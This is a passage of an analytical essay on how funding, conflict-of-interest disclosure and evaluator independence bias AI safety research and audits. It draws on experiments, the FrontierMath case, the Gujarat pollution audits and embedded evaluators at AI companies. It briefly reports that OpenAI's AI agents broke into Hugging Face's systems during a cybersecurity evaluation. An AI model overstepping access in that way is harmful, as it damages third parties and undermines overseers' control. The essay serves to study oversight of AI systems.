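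A sponsor's choice of test could affect the result more than any pressure on researchers to reach a particular answer. Suppose a model deceives its users in 1 percent of situations. A foundation that fears deception pays a team to try 200 situations, which gives an 87 percent chance of finding at least one case. A sponsor who expects little danger pays another team to try 20, which gives an 82 percent chance of finding none. The first team reports that the model deceives people and the second that it found no deception, though both worked honestly on the same model. If both published the number of situations they tried and the rate of deception they found, readers could see that the results were compatible.

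Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the adversarial collaboration in which the skeptics hardly changed their views, and Rosenberg and colleagues published that result. This is slight evidence that funding doesn't put strong pressure on conclusions. One study can't show how often sponsors accept unwelcome results, though, because readers don't see the studies that were never funded or finished.

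An AI company can gain from public fear of AI as well as from reassurance, so it is hard to say which conclusions suit it. Researchers who want to measure a funding effect should therefore write down which conclusions each sponsor would prefer before they look at the results. Otherwise they could explain almost any finding as one the sponsor wanted.

### How to measure the effect in AI

Oostrom's method would work for AI if several groups with different interests tested the same models. Suppose two developers each run the same safety test on both of their models, with these results (the scores are invented, and higher is safer):

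| Who ran the test | Developer A's model | Developer B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 84 | 78 | 6 points |
| Developer B | 80 | 82 | −2 points |

If the two developers are equally biased, A's true lead is 2 points, the average of 6 and −2. On that assumption, each developer has shifted the comparison by 4 points in its own favor. Opposing sponsors make the effect easier to see. In Oostrom's data, the effect was 83 percent when she compared only industry-funded trials, and 39 percent among pairs of drugs that had at least one trial without a sponsor.

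Some of the data needed to study this effect already exists. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matches developers' own scores with third-party scores for the same models on the same tests, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) records whether the developer or someone else reported each score. But these collections can include only released scores. To learn which scores are missing, researchers would need a registry in which evaluators list their tests before running them.

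A developer's higher score could also have an innocent cause. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal infections, notes that developers who test their own tools know how to get the best results from them. The same could be true of language models. To separate skill from bias, each team could publish its exact settings and use them to rerun the other team's test. If the gap disappears, the settings caused it, and the researchers can ask whether the developer had a good reason to choose them.

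A different study could measure whether grants influence beliefs about AI risk. Foundations rank applicants, and those just above the cutoff for funding are probably much like those just below it. Before the funding decisions, researchers could ask applicants to forecast near-term AI developments and estimate the chance of catastrophe, then ask both groups again two years later. If the funded group moved further toward the foundation's view than the unfunded group, the grants would be a more likely cause than the foundation's choice of people. Scoring the near-term forecasts would show whether the funded group had also become more accurate. The study should also include foundations that expect little danger, because their money could shift beliefs in the other direction.

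## Disclosure of financial interests

Nobody knows how much sponsors affect the results of AI safety research, but journals and conferences can at least require researchers to disclose who paid them. Disclosure could make beliefs more accurate. Readers who learn of a financial interest can give the claim less weight, and advisers who would be embarrassed to declare a conflict of interest can avoid having one.

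### Jars of coins

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people discount biased advice enough, in an experiment that Cain describes in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. In each of six rounds, an adviser who knew that a jar of coins held between $10 and $30 examined it closely and suggested a value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

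Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. For half of the advisers in this second group, a note in large bold type told the estimator how the adviser was paid. All advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

| Average | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
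|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. The gap between the advisers' suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance. Estimators therefore made larger errors when they knew about the conflict of interest. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

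Most people underestimated the value of the jars, which complicates the result. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the inflated advice brought the average guess close to that figure even as individual errors grew. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 on average when their interest was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and usually in the right direction, but they had more exaggeration to correct.

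People find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears a biased expert put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent may also find that number hard to disregard.

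Disclosure helps in some laboratory experiments, but in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An AI researcher who owns shares and sincerely believes what she says will not look like a liar, and readers may even trust her more for being open.

### Having nothing to declare

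Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help strangers estimate how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. The advisers knew the answer, while the strangers saw only nine of the dots. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

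Sah and Loewenstein then let 101 advisers choose how to be paid. They could earn $5 if the stranger's estimate was within 10 dots of the truth, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the second option, compared with 33 percent with disclosure. The strangers were right 35 percent of the time with disclosure and 14 percent without it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 16 percent when disclosure was mandatory, and 24 percent when it was voluntary.

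Disclosure did not make advisers with a conflict more honest. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose their interest, while advisers who had refused the conflict were accurate to within a dot on average. With disclosure, the average bias fell from 57 dots to 23, almost entirely because the share of advisers with a conflict fell from 39% to 16% (0.39 × 144 ≈ 56, and 0.16 × 146 ≈ 23).

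This is the best evidence for disclosure, but the advisers had to give up only a few dollars. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters more strongly as the temptation grows, because a free vacation is more embarrassing to declare than a free pen. That may not hold at an AI company where nearly everyone owns shares, since declaring them embarrasses nobody and refusing them could cost an employee a fortune. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think clients come first and increase it where they think self-interest comes first.

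### Discounting too much

Readers can also give a disclosure too much weight. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked physicians to judge summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 took part, and the researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was. They also varied what the summary revealed about funding. The physicians recognized better methods, but had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down high-quality and low-quality industry-funded studies by similar amounts.

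The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that the researchers thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. But standard quality checks do not account for the funding effect, so even a rigorous trial warrants somewhat less trust if it is sponsored.

In an example with invented numbers, an independent trial has an 80 percent chance of favoring a drug that works and a 10 percent chance of favoring one that doesn't. For a sponsored trial, the chances are 85 and 20 percent. A reader who initially thinks the drug has a 50 percent chance of working and then sees a favorable result should raise her estimate to 89 percent if the trial was independent and 81 percent if it was sponsored. She will be 8 points too confident if she ignores the sponsorship and 31 points too doubtful if she disregards the trial because of it.

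Other physicians have hardly reacted to disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials. Their confidence in the results, on a ten-point scale, was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts, than when it mentioned neither. Both differences could be due to chance, though the study was designed to detect only large effects. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate a trial of an invented drug. They rated its credibility 4.6 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.8 when it didn't, although they readily agreed afterwards that companies can influence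 results.

Kesselheim's physicians knew they were in a study of funding disclosures, but the French and Dutch doctors did not. Perhaps readers overlook a disclosure until someone points it out, and then discount good and bad work equally. People who argue about AI often point out their opponents' funding, so overreaction may be a greater danger there than inattention.

### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

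After public criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

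Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that it should have pushed harder to be open. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

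A company with access to a test can raise its score without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. If a model can solve 20 percent of problems like those on the test, chance alone typically moves its score on 300 of them by about 2.3 percentage points. The best of ten equally good versions would then score about 23.5 percent. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it could not have raised a score from 2 percent to 25 percent, but it could determine which of two closely matched companies scores higher.

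The set of 50 problems was meant to reassure people, but Epoch AI's staff gave conflicting accounts of whether it already existed. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer criticized this confusion and objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problems. Withholding the solutions offers limited protection, because a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them.

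Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make the same information public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest problems, now includes a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data repeats the funding notice beside its description of the scores, where people who never visit Epoch AI's site can see it. A funding notice could not have revealed the errors that Epoch AI corrected in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026.

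The organization is also unusually open about its other interests. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $13 million in grants from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024, and discloses that Epoch AI invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks. The stocks give it a reason to hope AI booms, while the grants come from a foundation that also funds work on AI's dangers. The page gives no amount for the OpenAI contract, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depended on it.

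### What conferences and reports require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to declare a paper's funding and any related outside financial interests. Authors add this statement only to the final paper, so reviewers, who see an anonymous version, can't mark down a good study because of its sponsor. This also keeps them from looking harder for choices the sponsor might have influenced. ICML and ICLR, two other leading conferences, collect information about authors' institutions and collaborators to keep colleagues from reviewing each other's work, but this doesn't tell readers which authors own company shares.

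The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists its contributors' affiliations. These identify company employees, but a university affiliation does not show whether a professor also advises an AI company or depends on funding from a foundation that expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

It is unclear how fully AI researchers comply with disclosure rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that most of the industry ties they found in social media research were not disclosed in the published papers. Compliance is easier to check in American medicine, because drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* identified 116 authors of studies on bowel disease who had received relevant payments. Of these authors, 77 percent had disclosed all of the payments,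 10 percent some and 13 percent none. No comparable database covers AI researchers, so readers usually have to trust the authors' own statements.

### Interests that forms omit

An author can fill in an ordinary disclosure form honestly and still leave out her most important financial interests. AI companies often pay employees partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, only after they have stayed for a certain time. Someone with $200,000 in vested shares and $1.8 million in unvested shares could truthfully declare $200,000 on a form that covers only what she owns. The unvested shares also give her a reason not to anger her employer.

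An expected job can influence a researcher as much as a current one. A doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company next year has nothing to declare yet, but she may avoid publishing a result that would embarrass the company. The same is true of a student who hopes to work for a group that campaigns against AI.

Authors usually name the foundations that support them. But a reader outside the field won't know what a foundation's staff believe about AI risk, and may assume that charitable money is neutral. It also matters whether an author plans to apply for funding again.

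Reputation and friendship rarely count as conflicts of interest, even for people who have spent years publicly warning of catastrophe or dismissing it. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, requires reporters to disclose romantic and financial relationships but explicitly excludes friendships. This exclusion is practical, because in a small field almost everyone would have a long list of friends to declare.

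### A disclosure for a claim about AI risk

A useful disclosure would help readers judge which way an interest might push the claim and how much freedom it had to do so. Suppose an AI company employee publishes a study concluding that catastrophe is unlikely. She could write something like this (the details are invented):

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Money that depends on AI | A third of my savings is in my employer's shares, and I will receive twice that amount if I stay until 2029. |
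| Jobs and grants in prospect | I have applied to a foundation whose director puts the risk above 10 percent. |
| Public record | I wrote in 2023 that the risk was below 1 percent. |
| Control over the work | My employer chose the models I tested and could delay publication by 30 days, but could not change the text. |
| Unpublished results | I ran six tests and report all six. |
| Likely direction of bias | My shares and my public record favor a low estimate. The grant application favors a high one. |

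With the information about control and unpublished results, readers can investigate whether other models would have failed the tests, instead of discounting the researcher's conclusion by an arbitrary amount. Disclosing a rough share of wealth is enough to show how much someone has at stake without publishing their bank balance.

A researcher might still exaggerate more after disclosing her interests, as the advisers with the coin jars did. Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) recommends involving an outside party and giving recipients time to deliberate. A conference could collect disclosure statements and publish them with the papers. It could also tell researchers about the disclosure form well before they start work, so that anyone who would dislike declaring shares in a company they plan to study has time to sell them or choose another subject.

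## Independence rules for funding, audits and evaluation

Independence rules limit what a company can do for, or to, the people who evaluate it, so that readers have less bias to correct. They try to remove conflicts of interest across whole professions, as a researcher removes her own when she sells her shares in a company before studying it instead of disclosing them. One such rule is a firewall, which lets a sponsor fund a researcher or auditor but gives the sponsor no control over questions, methods or publication.

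### Five controls

The result of an evaluation can shift in a company's favor if the company chooses the evaluator, pays it, grants it access, can block publication, or can end the relationship. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others, so it helps to check each one separately.

A company can bias a safety evaluation by choosing among evaluators, even if all of them are honest. Suppose three evaluators each give a model a preliminary safety score, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company hires the evaluator that gives the highest score, that score will be about 4 points too high on average.

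A company that pays its evaluator can delay a fee or hint at more work. Even if it does neither, the evaluator has a reason to hope that her client does well, and that kind of hope biased people's judgment in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues.

Whoever controls an evaluator's access determines what she can find. If a model misbehaved in 5 of 100 training runs and she examines 10 at random, she has about a 42 percent chance of seeing at least one bad run. If the company instead gives her 10 runs it considers typical, she may have almost no chance, even if the company only meant to save her time.

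When a company can block publication of a review, a clean published report is weaker evidence that its model is safe. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious problem in 80 percent of unsafe models and raises a false alarm about 10 percent of safe ones. A clean report then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the company can commission four such reviews and publish only a clean one, it will almost certainly have one to publish if the model is safe, but it has a 59 percent chance of having one even if the model is unsafe. The published report then multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

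Finally, an evaluator who can lose a client has a reason to please it. Let *V* be the profit she expects from future work, *d* the increase in her chance of losing that work if she reports a problem, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *K* what exposure would cost her. Hiding the problem pays if

*dV* > *pK*

Suppose an evaluator has $5 million of future work at stake, and an honest report raises her chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is $2 million. If being exposed for dishonesty would cost her $10 million but has only a 5 percent chance, the expected cost of dishonesty is $500,000. Most evaluators in this position probably don't do the calculation, but find it easier to believe that a borderline result is a pass.

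### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

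The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the new system and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did.

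Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, says audits were 80 percent more likely to be falsely favorable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That understates the result, because an 80 percent lower rate in the new system means the rate in the old one was five times as high. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. They seem to have done so because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

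The researchers could compare each report with a second reading from the same chimney, so they measured accuracy more directly than most studies of remedies in this debate do. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. But the auditors probably knew the true readings all along, so the experiment corrected dishonest reporting rather than sincere bias.

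The researchers also tested the changes as a package. In the example above, random assignment would cut *d* to zero, because the client could no longer take its business elsewhere. Spot checks that raised the chance of exposure from 5 percent to 20 percent would also remove the gain from hiding the problem, because the expected cost of exposure would rise to $2 million. Either change might have been enough in Gujarat, or both might have been needed, so a government that copied only the central pool couldn't count on the same results.

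Someone could repeat a safety test on the same version of an AI model, much as the technicians repeated the readings, but no one can check a forecast of catastrophe that way.

### Funders who want different answers

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute in Boston has balanced industry money with money from the industry's regulator. Car and engine makers share the cost of its main air pollution research program with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Neither funder decides which scientists get the money. One committee of scientists selects the studies, another reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of which funder they help.

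Its best-known test came from two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities study followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. An American Cancer Society study of more than 500,000 people found a 17 percent difference between the dirtiest and cleanest areas. The agency relied heavily on both studies when it set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep confidential.

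The researchers instead gave the data to the institute, which selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to check their work. In 2000 Krewski's team reported differences of 28 and 18 percent, almost the same as the originals. It also found complications, including a weaker link among people with more education and a link between deaths and sulfur dioxide. The carmakers had helped pay for this review, and its main finding supported rules they had reason to oppose.

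This single case, which people cite because the result is surprising, doesn't show how often the institute would reach such a conclusion. Still, the structure gives each funder a reason to look for bias that helps the other. It would work less well if both funders wanted the same answer. Either funder could also still respond to unwelcome results by cutting its contribution.

### Credit ratings

In a 2012 version of the Gujarat paper, Duflo and colleagues name credit ratings as another market with the conflict of interest they studied. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the large agencies began charging the borrowers.

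Moody's began charging borrowers for bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too, because its ratings rose. This is good evidence that payment affected the ratings, although it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate.

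Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006, before the financial crisis. The banks that created such securities chose and paid the agency that rated them, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion before hiring the most favorable. Conflicts of interest can't explain the whole failure, since many investors who bought these securities with their own money also misjudged the housing market.

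In 2010 the US Senate voted for a reform similar to Gujarat's, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. Congress replaced the proposal with a requirement to study it, and the regulator never set up the board. The largest agencies are still chosen and paid by the borrowers whose securities they rate.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

METR measures what AI models can do and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations, but won't take them from employees of the leading AI companies. METR says it does accept free use of those companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. These rules cover payment, but a company can still decide what METR sees.

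In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days at OpenAI's offices, then two more invitations, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest of its own.)

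On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators would work inside a company for months instead of testing a finished model from outside.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

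Anthropic thinks evaluators of leading models should have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Its arrangements with other evaluators are weaker by that standard. The biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will directly pay the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

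OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

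These terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

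The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes the publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but don't let it request redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm true but embarrassing statements.

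Employees may keep quiet anyway. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that shortly before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues who aren't sure what the rules allow have a reason to tell evaluators less.

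Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its evaluation as essential to the agreement. The right matters because readers who know that Apollo examined only selected training data won't assume there were no problems just because Apollo found none.

### What the law requires, and when

Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation.

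The developer must hire the auditor, so it keeps the same control over its auditor that plants had under Gujarat's old system. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

Lawyers disagree about who will see the full results. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes summarized and redacted reports for both the public and the state. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes redacted summaries for the public and full reports for state officials. Under the second reading, a company could not use redactions to hide a bad finding from the regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

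California legislators have taken up a different weakness: anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. As drafted, the bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll in a state registry from 2027 and let people report their misconduct. The registry could expose auditors with bad records, but companies would still choose and pay their own auditors.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and appoint an independent board committee to oversee its controls. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports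 that OpenAI counts its four assessments toward its commitments under the accord.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can block publication | Who can end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual reviews | Company and METR | METR's donors | Company | Depends on the agreement | Either side | Operating |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Taxpayers | Companies, voluntarily | Institute withholds sensitive details | Either side | Operating, but can't compel access |
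| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, by invitation | METR took no payment | OpenAI, for six days | Investigators published findings | Finished | Completed in August 2026 |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | No veto, but narrow redactions | Either side | In effect since October |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Standards unsettled | Either side | Announced |
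| Four assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no payment | OpenAI, within agreed limits | OpenAI can seek redactions | Short pilots, renewed by agreement | Signed in November |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Public gets redacted summaries | Developer, but it must have an auditor | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Audited company | Audited company | Left to the parties | Audited company | Planned for 2027 |
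| White House accord | Each company | Left to each company | Each company | Left to each company | Each company | Voluntary promise |

In every arrangement except the British one, the company has at least some say over who evaluates it. No arrangement assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common pool. Illinois will require companies to have an auditor, but until 2028 every American arrangement in the table depends on the companies' consent.

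### An outside measure of automated research

AI companies publish figures on how much their models speed up their own research, but no outsider had checked them until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff, under an arrangement that began before the embedded program.

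One estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the estimate uses scores on Anthropic's own version of a capability index. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with progress that is less than twice as fast, unless something else, such as computing power, is limiting progress.

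Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. It also concludes that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July, a finding the company may not have wanted. This suggests that METR's access didn't make it unwilling to disagree with Anthropic.

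Anthropic's preferred answer is less clear. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Rapid progress could both attract investors and alarm regulators. No outside group appears to have published a similar assessment of OpenAI, so readers can't compare the two companies on an independent measure.

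### Expertise, capture, cost and secrecy

Strict independence rules could exclude the people who know the most. METR needs staff who understand how companies train their models, and it has to compete with those companies to hire them, as Elizabeth Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois bill because there are no established standards or certifications for AI auditors. The bill's House sponsor answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

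Excluding insiders removes bias but also loses expertise, so the better choice depends on the size of each. Suppose an insider's estimates have a random error of 5 points and a bias of *b* points in the company's favor, while an outsider's have a random error of 10 points and no bias. The average squared errors are 25 + *b*² and 100, so the outsider is more accurate only if the insider's bias is greater than about 8.7 points. Rules can also target the bias while keeping the expertise. For example, an evaluator could hire former company researchers on condition that they sell their shares and wait a year before assessing their old employer. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

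Companies might also respond to stricter evaluators by giving them less access. This is a serious objection to voluntary schemes, because an evaluator who refuses a company's money still needs its permission. Only a legal duty to provide access would remove that threat. A regulator would have to specify how much access is required, since a company can comply with a vague duty by providing very little.

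A common pool shifts power to whoever manages it. A foundation managing the pool that expects catastrophe might sincerely prefer evaluators who find danger, while a government that wants its companies to win a technological race might prefer evaluators who find none. Random assignment limits the manager's influence, but the manager still decides who qualifies for the list. A partial solution, modeled on the Health Effects Institute, is to fund the pool from sources with opposing interests. For AI, these might be developers, insurers who would pay for accidents, and foundations on different sides of the debate. Their interests would need to conflict on the specific question being evaluated, but developers and governments may both want reassuring answers.

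Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. A levy could send some of that money through a pool without increasing the total. Annual audits would burden smaller developers more, which is a reason for a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois.

The hardest objection is that evidence about how a company speeds up its research could, if disclosed, help competitors do the same or help criminals steal a model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions to METR's assessment on these grounds in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that full publication would show others how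 to go faster.

That is a good argument against showing the evidence to everyone, but it applies much less to a second team of evaluators. Krewski's team checked the air pollution studies without making the participants' data public, and bank examiners routinely read records that customers never see. A regulator could give another group the same access as METR, under the same duty of confidentiality, and let it publish its own estimate of the acceleration. The regulator could also have a random selection of METR's assessments repeated, so that METR, like the auditors in Gujarat, would not know in advance which ones would be checked.

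## Red teams and appointed critics

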